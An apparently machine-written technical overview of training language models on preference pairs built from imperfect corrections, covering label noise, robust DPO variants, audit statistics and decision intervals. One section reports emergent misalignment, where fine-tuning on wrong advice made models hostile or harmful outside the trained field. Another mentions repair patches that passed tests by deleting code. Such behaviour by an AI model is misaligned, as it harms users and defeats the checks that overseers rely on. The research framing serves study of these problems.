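Suppose a dataset has 8,000 pairs and 800 of them are inverted. If the errors are random, about 10 per cent of the labels are wrong for every kind of prompt. Let m now stand for the margin in favour of the response that is really better. The correct labels pull m up with strength 1 − σ(m), and the wrong ones pull it down with strength σ(m). If a share e of the labels is wrong, the two balance at:

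m = log((1 − e) / e)

When e is 0.1, m is about 2.2. The model prefers the better response on every kind of prompt, though less strongly than it would with clean labels.

Now suppose that all 800 errors fall among 1,000 prompts in which the user mentions a second medicine, because the reviser tends to drop the warning about it. For those prompts, 80 per cent of the labels are wrong and m is log(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.4, so the model learns to prefer answers without the warning. It does well on the other 7,000 prompts. An audit of a random sample would find about 10 per cent of labels wrong in both cases.

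These margins apply when the model can distinguish the two groups of prompts and treats the pairs within each group alike. Real training is more complicated, but simulations show the same pattern. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated a simple preference model and measured the angle between the learned and true preferences. For standard DPO, the average angle was 0.38 with random label flips and 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, it was about 0.15 in both designs.

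Errors that survive an acceptance check are probably concentrated, because the check removes the kinds of error it can detect. Suppose 100 corrections contain a wrong number and another 100 lack a vital qualification. If the check catches 95 of the former and 40 of the latter, 60 of the 65 surviving errors are missing qualifications. The reviser's habits and repeated attempts at hard prompts concentrate the errors further. In program repair, for example, nearly all of GenProg's patches that passed the tests simply deleted code. Nobody seems to have measured how concentrated the remaining errors are in a dataset of text corrections, so a builder should examine the errors by topic and type as well as count them.

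### What noise-robust training assumes

Several variants of DPO try to allow for wrong labels. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, set out the two best-known formulas. Let L be the ordinary loss for a pair, L′ the loss with its label reversed, and ε the estimated share of wrong labels:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)L + εL′

rDPO loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

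The first keeps the model from becoming too confident in any label. The second is designed so that, if a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the loss on average equals the loss with clean labels. Both use the same ε for every pair.

That assumption fails in the medicine example. With ε set to 0.1, the correct overall figure, cDPO changes the margin on the 1,000 affected prompts from −1.4 to −1.0, so the model still prefers the wrong responses. rDPO lowers it to −1.9, which is worse than no correction, because its formula treats the 20 per cent of correct labels as part of the noise.

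Even random errors are hard to undo. Luo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs, flipping some labels at random. A reward model then compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by standard DPO on the unflipped labels. A score of 50 means the two did equally well.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
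| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, weights each pair separately and reduces the weight when the model's prediction strongly conflicts with the label. It performed well when labels were flipped, but it also scored 52.8 with no flips added, so part of its advantage is unrelated to the added errors. It flagged only about 30 per cent of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the unflipped pairs.

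Such methods also can't reliably tell whether a label was flipped when the margin is small and each pair has only one label. Even if the true margin m is known and the label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|m|), which is 3 per cent for a margin of 3.5 but 27 per cent for a margin of 1.

Concentrated errors also cause a problem for methods that use the model's disagreement with a label to find mistakes. In the medicine example, the model has learned the wrong preference, so it would disagree with the correct labels, and the method would flag those. The simulations are consistent with this. When flips depended on an unrelated feature, RW-DPO had the lowest angle error of the methods tested, but at 0.57 it was barely better than standard DPO.

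*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents FA-DPO, a method that estimates the chance that each pair's label is wrong from features such as the lengths of the responses. If the estimate is 50 per cent, the pair has no effect on training. If it is higher, the model is trained to prefer the response labelled as worse. In a test where 40 per cent of the training labels were flipped, with the flips depending on the pairs' features, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9 per cent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with between 64 and 66 per cent for DPO, cDPO and rDPO.

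The test suited FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues generated the flipped labels with the same type of formula that the method fits, and length was one of the features that influenced the flips. In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which features influence the errors. Nobody can tell from the labels alone, because a group with 80 per cent wrong labels looks the same as a group where people really do prefer the other kind of answer, so someone has to check a sample from the group.

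Kong and colleagues get outside information of this kind from about 50 pairs with trusted labels. They train a helper model on these pairs, then swap the labels of other pairs if it assigns the chosen response a surprisingly low probability. The trusted pairs would have to include the kind of prompt where errors are concentrated. Synthetic corrections raise another difficulty, because the rejected response is often the model's own text and the chosen one is not. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that a model trained on their CLAIR revisions still gave the originals a higher probability than the revisions. If the helper model also wrote the originals, it could flag good corrections just because another model wrote them.

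### Whether the chosen response has to be good

Anyone training on imperfect corrections needs to know whether it is enough for a correction to be better than the original. Two studies from summer 2025 trained the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model. They had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write the rejected responses, without checking any pair. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o scored them, gave 63.0. The trained model also scored well above the 3-billion-parameter model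 that wrote the chosen responses, which averaged 57.5.

A small experiment shows how preference training can push a model beyond its examples. A Llama model normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. It wrote 4.4 after training to imitate answers with three headings, but 81.1 after training to prefer three headings over two, making nearly every word a heading. When the researchers reversed the labels, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1, almost the same as before training. The model had learned that more headings were better, and no pair showed an answer being rejected for having too many. Training on a reviser's corrections could exaggerate the reviser's bad habits in the same way.

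Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five responses from best to worst. They first kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, then kept the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. These are their results on about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback:

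| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare answers to general questions and adjusts for length, while GSM8K has arithmetic problems with known answers. Better chosen responses made a large difference on AlpacaEval 2, but improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept this gap roughly constant, and better chosen responses still added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

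The studies agree on more than their titles suggest:

| | Geng and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How quality varied | Size of the model that wrote the response | Reward model's score for the response |
| Main measure | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2, with four other benchmarks |
| Weak chosen over weaker rejected | Improved the model | Improved the model |
| A wider gap | Helped up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale | Helped slightly |
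| A better chosen response | Helped until it matched the starting model, then made little difference | Kept helping on AlpacaEval 2 |

Differences in how results were measured may explain much of the remaining disagreement, which is about chosen responses that are better than the starting model's own. Pan and colleagues selected responses that a reward model rated highly, and the large gains came on a benchmark scored by a judge model. On GSM8K, training on the low-ranked chosen responses and training on the best gave scores only 1.1 points apart. A builder may therefore need excellent chosen responses to improve how answers read, while weaker ones are enough to improve some skills.

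The theory in Pan and colleagues' paper also leaves room for both results. If training could reach the lowest possible loss, the probability of each response would be proportional to:

starting probability × (frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β)

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, the formula reduces to the distribution of chosen responses, so the model can do no better than copy them. But at a more usual β of 0.1, the exponent is 10. A kind of response twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones would then become about 1,000 times as likely relative to one equally common in both. Actual training stops far short of this, but the formula shows how a model can come to favor a kind of response much more strongly than its chosen examples do.

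Neither study shows that factual errors in chosen responses are harmless. In the dataset that worked best for Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 per cent of the labels, so the model improved even though roughly a fifth of them may have been wrong. They also prove, for a simple classifier, that learning from weak teachers usually works because the teachers' errors are unlikely to match the student's. This result is less reassuring when a model corrects its own answers or when the reviser and the student share a misconception.

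A correctly ordered pair can also do harm. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the only datasets that made the model worse paired chosen responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with rejected responses from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one. Training lowered the probability of both responses. The researchers suspect this hurt the model because both were much better than what it normally wrote.

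### What revised pairs do in training

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested revisions by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CLAIR pairs and on a comparison set, Stronger Preferred, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. They also designed two training objectives that control how each response's probability changes. APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one's more, and is meant for chosen responses that are worse than the model's usual output.

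They measured accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, after each of 18 passes through the data. These are the changes in percentage points on two versions of the benchmark, averaged over all 18:

| Pairs and objective | June version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR, APO-zero | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| CLAIR, DPO | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| CLAIR, APO-down | −5.2 | −3.6 |
| Stronger Preferred, APO-zero | −2.7 | −12.0 |
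| Stronger Preferred, DPO | −6.9 | −4.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points is for the best of the 18 passes on the June version, chosen by its score on the same questions. The averages are a better guide, and revision still does better on them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both datasets, but the fresh answers differed from the originals in many irrelevant ways, and the model learned those differences too. The results also depend heavily on the objective, and CLAIR did not always do best. On AlpacaEval 2, the largest gain came from pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by the model.

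The training objective APO-zero raises the probability of the whole chosen response, including any errors, so it suits corrections that someone has checked. APO-down would fit better when the correction is only the less bad of two poor answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggested choosing the objective separately for each pair but did not test this.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, show that training can make a model worse when the builder assumes that the stronger model is always right. They collected one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B for each of 60,000 prompts. When they always labelled Gemma's response as better, training left two Llama models worse than before on six of eight measures. When a reward model labelled the same responses, both models improved on all eight, although it still labelled Gemma's response as better about 70 per cent of the time.

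The fixed label also tied every difference in style between Gemma and Mistral to the preference. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and the trained models picked up such habits. Geng and colleagues also always preferred the larger model and got good results, but their two models came from the same family and probably wrote more alike. In a correction dataset, the chosen response in every pair has the reviser's style, so the risk is closer to the one Huang and Goyal found.

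One proposed score for choosing pairs divides the difference in reward by how much the two responses differ in text and probability. Selecting pairs with high scores improved most results. But a light revision with one invented sentence could also score well if the reward model misses the invention.

The pairs with the largest gap in reward are not reliably the best for training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Taking more samples generally brought no lasting improvement and sometimes made the model worse. For one Llama model, replacing the lowest-scoring response with one about two standard deviations below average raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 43.1 to 48.1. Pairs with small gaps also trained poorly. When several corrections are available, these results favour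 a pair that shows a clear improvement rather than the pair with the largest gap.

### When the rejected response was already right

If a builder labels every revision as better without checking the original, training lowers the probability of many correct answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured how often rejected answers were correct when teaching models new facts. A model was first trained on text containing the facts, then answered questions about them. They used its answer as the rejected response and a reference answer as the chosen one. A judge model found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct on QuALITY, a test about long articles, and 85 per cent on AToKE, a test about facts that change over time.

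Standard DPO reduced overall accuracy on AToKE from 88.5 to 73.8 per cent because it made correct answers that the model could already produce less likely. Yamamoto and Kawahara's method reverses the label whenever the rejected answer was factually correct, and it raised accuracy to 98.2 per cent. On QuALITY, the method raised accuracy from 56.2 per cent before preference training to 59.2 per cent at best, while standard DPO stayed near the starting point even with its best settings. Training only on pairs whose answers differed factually, without reversing any labels, gave 55.8 per cent.

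Reversing the labels is meant to cancel the difference in style between the model's answers and the references, and does not imply that the model's answers were better. If p is the share of pairs with a factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of p / (1 − p) relative to an ordinary one. On AToKE that is about 0.17, so about six reversed pairs balance one ordinary pair. Without the weight, the reversed majority would teach the opposite style. The AToKE results need confirming, because they come from one run per model and the model that decided which labels to reverse also marked the final answers.

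A simpler method is to treat such pairs as ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style and pick the "better" one at random. For a tie, the average loss over both possible labels is:

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tie is lowest when the margin m is 0, so training on ties teaches the model to be indifferent. By contrast, collecting more ordinary pairs from the same source does not remove a preference for the source's style, because the new pairs contain the same pattern. A tie has more effect when the model has a strong preference, and none when the model is already indifferent. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest margins, and in their tests this reduced reliance on style by a similar amount with fewer ties. A dataset builder can find such pairs among corrections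 that changed only the style of a right answer.

### Effects beyond the topic of the errors

Training on wrong answers can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this with 6,000 generated questions in each of several fields, using correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused harmful or hostile behaviour well outside the field. The subtly wrong answers, which are more like wrong corrections that pass a check, had a slightly larger effect.

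*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 3 7B, an open model. A judge considered more than 95 per cent of the model's test answers acceptable before fine-tuning, but found more than 40 per cent unacceptable after it was fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The model trained on career advice did worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also gave bad answers about its own views and everyday relationships.

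*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping earlier often prevented it.

All three studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given, and their advice datasets consisted of wrong answers. A preference dataset with a few wrong corrections is a much milder case. Preference training also uses the rejected response, and preferring a small error over a large one may teach a model something quite different from imitating the small error. It is an open question whether inverted pairs can cause the broad effect. But some developers fine-tune on the chosen responses before preference training, which trains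 the model to imitate any wrong corrections among them.

### What to do with each pair

These rules follow from the loss and the experiments above. No study has tested them together on a dataset of corrections.

| Original and correction | Action |
|---|---|
| Original wrong, correction right | Keep |
| Original right, correction wrong | Swap |
| Both right, no difference that matters | Treat as a tie |
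| Correction fixes one fault but adds or leaves another | Repair again |
| Both wrong and beyond repair, or nobody can tell which is better | Discard |

The pairs to keep should be those in which the correction clearly improves the response and changes little else. If the reviser always adds headings or extra length, the dataset builder can remove these additions from the correction or add them to the original response too.

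A swap is safe only if the original answer is good in its own right. Even then, it may teach the model little, because the original is often the model's own text and the correction contains an error the model might never make. When Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model to prefer its own answers over a smaller model's, its average score rose by only 0.4 points. Swapping every pair in a group with mostly wrong labels would still leave some errors. In the medicine example, 200 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong after the swap, so it is better to check the pairs one by one.

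If the two responses are tied, the builder can include the pair twice, choosing a different response each time. If clarity is one of the aims, and reviewers who did not know which response was the revision agree that the revision is clearer, the pair is not a tie and can stay as it is.

If a correction is partly right, it is usually best to repair it again. In the Everest example, deleting the sentence about the North Ridge leaves a pair that differs only in the year. The builder can also pair the repaired answer with the faulty correction, which teaches the model to avoid the invented route. For the paracetamol answer, the second repair would restore the instruction to count the sachet as a dose. If a correction can't be repaired, the builder can still use the pair for preference training, provided the correction is clearly less wrong than the original answer and its remaining error is minor.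 The correction should not be included in any set of answers for the model to imitate.

Discarding a pair does little harm when many similar pairs remain. But if most of the discarded pairs concern the same kind of prompt, the model gets no training on the questions the reviser found hardest. The builder should then ask a knowledgeable person to write answers to some of those questions.

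## Recording unresolved labels and comparing pipelines

Even after checking and review, a dataset builder won't know whether every chosen response is correct, but they can estimate how many are wrong by having people judge a random sample of accepted corrections. If 30 of 200 are wrong, the estimate for the whole dataset is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 21 per cent. In a dataset of 10,000 accepted corrections, that is roughly 1,100 to 2,100 wrong ones. Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. With 800 items and the same share wrong, it would still run from 13 to 18 per cent.

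Unresolved items add uncertainty that a larger sample would not remove. Suppose reviewers checked 200 corrections, found 30 wrong and could not decide about another 12. The share wrong in the sample is then between 15 and 21 per cent, and sampling error widens the range to about 11 to 27 per cent. Dropping the 12 would give a single figure of 16 per cent, but that assumes the unresolved corrections are wrong as often as the resolved ones.

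*SALUS* (2026) reports an audit of the same size on BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The researchers drew 200 of 1,534 tasks at random, reviewed them by hand and found errors in 68, or 34 per cent. Calculated as above, the interval is about 28 to 41 per cent. The researchers also confirmed that the sample had a similar mix of difficulty levels and databases to the full set. This check can reveal a sampling mistake, but only random selection protects against differences that nobody recorded.

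A judge model can mark far more items than people can, but its error rates need an interval too. Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 corrections, and in a trial it accepted 30 of 100 known-wrong corrections and rejected 10 of 100 known-right ones. Adjusting for those mistakes, as for human reviewers, gives an estimate of 83 per cent correct. The formula recommended in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval of about 76 to 94 per cent. Nearly all of that width comes from the 200 trial items, so judging another 10,000 corrections would barely narrow it.

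### Samples of suspicious items

The error rate in a sample chosen because its items looked suspicious can't be applied to the whole dataset. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company picked because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks. Applying that rate to the whole benchmark would suggest nearly 300 faulty tasks, but the engineers found about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, and did not examine the other 362. The unexamined tasks probably contain fewer tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 kept passing them, but they could easily contain tests that are too lenient.

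A builder can still concentrate on suspicious items if they also sample the rest and weight the results by group size. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 accepted corrections. Reviewers check 100 flagged corrections and find 40 wrong, then check 100 unflagged ones and find 5 wrong. Pooling the two samples overstates the error rate at 22.5 per cent. Scaling each sample to the size of its group gives an estimated 400 wrong corrections among the flagged and 450 among the unflagged, or 8.5 per cent of the dataset.

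*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this method. It weights each checked item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so every item must have a known chance above zero. Nobody can reconstruct those chances for items that someone picked because they looked odd. The method assigns more reviews to large groups with uncertain labels. In the example, it would assign about 160 of the 200 reviews to the unflagged group.

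Reviewers are often tempted to check the confidence interval after each batch and stop once it seems narrow enough. An ordinary 95 per cent interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so stopping this way makes it less reliable than the stated 95 per cent. Lin and colleagues use intervals that stay valid whenever the reviewer stops. On 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, their method typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same guarantee. They did not test it on preference data.

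The Kenyan data also show that one overall error rate is not enough, because some mistakes matter much more than others. Correcting the labels cut a measure of species diversity from 8.16 to 4.94. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common species may change little. A builder should likewise report missing safety warnings separately from minor errors.

### Comparing two revisers

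A builder choosing between two revisers needs to know which produces more correct corrections, but some of the labels will be missing. Repair researchers face the same problem when they compare tools, and many count every unreviewed patch as wrong. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, instead calculates the smallest and largest differences in success rate that the missing labels allow, and calls this range the decision interval. The comparison is decided if the interval excludes zero, because no way of filling in the missing labels would change the winner, and open otherwise.

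Suppose revisers A and B each correct the same 200 flawed answers:

| A's correction | B's correction | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 30 |
| Wrong | Correct | 15 |
| Unresolved | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Unresolved | 10 |
| Both correct or both wrong | | 125 |

The last row doesn't affect the comparison. Let a be the number of A's 20 unresolved corrections that are in fact correct, and b the number of B's 10:

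difference = (30 + a − 15 − b) / 200

The difference ranges from +2.5 percentage points, when a is 0 and b is 10, to +17.5, when a is 20 and b is 0, so A is better on these prompts whatever the unresolved labels turn out to be.

If both corrections for a prompt were unresolved, either could be the only correct one, so each such prompt would widen the interval by half a point at each end. Labeling both wrong would record a tie and hide this uncertainty. If the two corrections were identical, the prompt would not widen the interval, because they must share a label.

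The known labels could also be mistaken. Nafis counts how many would have to be wrong to reopen a decided comparison. Here, five errors among the 370 known labels would be enough if all five favoured A, so the result is fragile.

The decision interval also doesn't show how A and B would compare on other prompts. In the worst case for A, it wins 30 of the 200 prompts and B wins 25. If the prompts are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in win rates runs from about −5 to +10 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, the builder can report that A did better on this set but can't conclude that it would do better on another.

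### What further checking can settle

Now suppose B has 20 unresolved corrections instead of 10, with five fewer prompts on which both pipelines were correct and five fewer on which both were wrong. The interval becomes −2.5 to +17.5 points, which includes zero, so either pipeline could be better. Whether more checking can settle the comparison depends on what the check can establish.

Tests can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right, and many checks on text have the same limit. A correction is refuted if it makes a claim that contradicts a trusted source, but it remains unresolved if a search finds no contradiction. Confirming it requires something like a knowledgeable reviewer or a reference that covers everything the user needs.

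Showing that any six of B's unresolved corrections are wrong is enough to settle this comparison in A's favour, because it raises the lower end of the interval to +0.5 points. Refuting A's corrections would only lower the upper end, so a builder who wants to know the winner should check B's first.

A builder who can only refute corrections can never show that B is better, though, even if it is. If 18 of B's unresolved corrections were correct and only two of A's, B would be ahead by one prompt, but the builder would not know which pipeline was better.

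Nafis proves a general result about this, using the difference that would remain if every unresolved item were wrong. In the example, that is (30 − 15) / 200, or +7.5 points. Refuting an item doesn't change this value, which already counts the item as wrong. The value always lies inside the decision interval, and each refutation narrows the interval towards it. If the value is zero, the interval will always include zero, so refutations alone cannot decide the comparison.

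This would happen if A and B were each known to win 20 prompts. With 20 unresolved corrections for A and 10 for B, the interval for A's lead over B would be −5 to +10 points. Refuting all ten of B's corrections would raise the lower end to zero, which still allows a tie. Confirming one of A's as well would show that A is ahead.

A builder can do this calculation before paying for any review. Nafis recommends first checking whether the planned evidence could decide the comparison, then whether the items to be checked include the ones that matter. If they do, the builder can use failure rates from a small pilot to estimate the chance of success.

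### Results from a repair archive

Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Defects4J bugs, which 14 model configurations had produced for an earlier study of the repair tool RepairLLaMA. The comparisons were between a trained selector, which picks one patch per bug, and 16 other ways of picking. Only 3.9 per cent of the patches had no label. The archived labels decided 12 of the 16 comparisons, all in the selector's favour, but the four that stayed open involved its closest rivals:

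| Rival method | Selector's lead if unlabelled patches count as wrong | Decision interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selector without its final stage | +1.02 | 0.00 to +1.43 |
| Single-stage version | +1.84 | 0.00 to +2.25 |
| Version not told which model wrote each patch | +3.11 | −1.57 to +4.34 |
| Top patch from the best single configuration | 0.00 | −1.23 to +2.25 |

The usual convention would have reported the first three as wins, although the labels did not rule out a tie in two of them or a loss in the third. Later evidence settled all four in the selector's favor. Those results are fragile, since two to nine wrong labels would make each one undecided again, compared with 29 to 64 for the other twelve.

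The last comparison in the table shows the limit on refutation. Its value was zero with every unlabelled patch counted as wrong, and three rounds of tests, which took 34.7 hours of computing time, could not settle it. Nafis settled it with another 0.8 hours by rerunning patches that were equivalent to the developer's fix but that the archive had recorded as failing. Most of them passed, which confirmed some patches as correct.

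Before a further round of tests, Nafis published predictions for eight open comparisons, and all eight came true. This is less striking than it sounds, because seven of the predictions were that the comparison would stay open. The other was that the tests would decide the comparison.

A method that clearly wins on one benchmark may not win on others. On two other benchmarks, the same selector lost to a simple rule that picks whichever patch the models generated most often.

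Nafis also re-examined the RepairLLaMA patches that Williams and colleagues used to test overfitting detectors. People had labelled 79 of these patches as overfitting without reviewing them, after finding a correct patch for the same bug. If those labels are treated as unknown, we cannot tell which detector is better in any of the ten pairwise comparisons between the five detectors. Random selection still matches or beats every detector on at least 85.7 per cent of the bugs in this set that have a correct patch.

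### When a check treats two pipelines differently

Known labels can favour one pipeline if the check makes more mistakes on the other's output. Nafis found a way to look for such mistakes in archived results without running any tests. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and such a copy should pass as long as the fix lies within the code the model was replacing. If the archive records that the copy failed, the likely cause is a fault in the harness, the software that inserts each patch and runs the tests.

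GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA both produced exact copies for 51 bugs. On these bugs, the archive recorded 33.5 per cent of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5 per cent of RepairLLaMA's. Most of GPT-4's recorded failures were compilation errors. Nafis reran 80 copies recorded as failures across the whole archive. Of these, 71 gave a clear result, and 68 of those passed. Comparing the models using the archive's recorded results would therefore have penalised GPT-4 for correct work.

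Rerunning a random sample of failures would probably have missed the problem. Nafis reran 160 other failures from the five configurations whose copies failed most often, and 147 of the 152 that gave a clear result failed again. Most of the patches that failed were wrong, so the few correct ones barely affected the total.

Automatic checkers for mathematics answers have a similar fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit that tested four checker configurations on rewritten reference answers that were mathematically identical to the originals. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of them. Errors can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one widely used checker accepted about 92 per cent of the correct answers from two reasoning models, and a larger share of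 those from weaker models. A builder using that checker to compare revisers could underrate the stronger one.

In prose, copies like those Nafis used will be scarce except among short answers. The builder can instead rewrite known-correct answers in each reviser's usual style and format, run them through the acceptance check, and report the rejection rate for each reviser. This method is an inference from the work on code and mathematics, and nobody appears to have tried it on preference data.

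### A record of the evidence

A label of "correct" can mean that a response matched a reference, or that a judge or two experts accepted it. Wu and colleagues propose recording the evidence for such labels under five headings, which they applied to 33 studies and audits of program repair and related coding tasks. The entries below apply the headings to an invented dataset of corrected answers about over-the-counter medicines.

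| Heading | What to record | Entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and exposure | Where the checks came from, and what the reviser learned from them | Pharmacists wrote a checklist for each prompt in advance. The reviser saw the failed items and had up to three attempts. Nobody used the final audit to select corrections. |
| Behavioural scope | What the checks cover | Adult doses and the medicines named in the prompt. The checklist does not cover children's doses or claims on other subjects. |
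| Oracle basis and dependence | Who or what supplied the expected answers, and any link to the reviser | Pharmacists worked from official advice. The judge model belongs to the same family as the reviser. Whether either model saw these prompts in training is not established. |
| Execution integrity | What actually ran, including errors | Of 12,000 prompts, 10,000 gave an accepted correction and 1,850 failed all three attempts. The other 150 had a judge verdict that the software could not read. |
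| Adjudication | How people reached the final labels | Two pharmacists judged 200 random accepted corrections, and a third settled disputes: 158 correct, 30 wrong and 12 unresolved. In nine of the 12, the prompt did not give the user's age or weight. |

The medicine checklist determined which corrections to keep, so it would not count as a held-out check even if the reviser had never seen its wording.

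Wu and colleagues distinguish "not established" from a documented absence, so that entry under training data means only that the builder doesn't know whether the models saw the prompts. Wu and colleagues also don't combine the headings into a score, because careful adjudication can't make up for a check that covers the wrong thing.

The adjudication entry should also state the rule that reviewers followed, because their agreement does not show how strict they were. Two annotators in Nafis's study agreed on all 104 patches they judged, but they followed a stricter rule than the archive's reviewers, one that required a patch to behave exactly like the developer's fix. They rejected 13 of 30 patches that the archive's reviewers had accepted, several of them because of a difference in an error message or in the order of a calculation.

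The dataset should keep each unresolved item labeled as unresolved, with the reason. Someone training a model can then leave these pairs out, while someone studying the reviser can count them both ways. If the builder deletes them, nobody else can calculate a decision interval or return to the hard cases with better sources.

Wu and colleagues have not measured how much the record would vary depending on who fills it in, or whether it leads to better decisions. Some entries require judgement, such as whether two models from the same company count as independent. A builder could have a second person complete the record separately, then publish any entries that differ.
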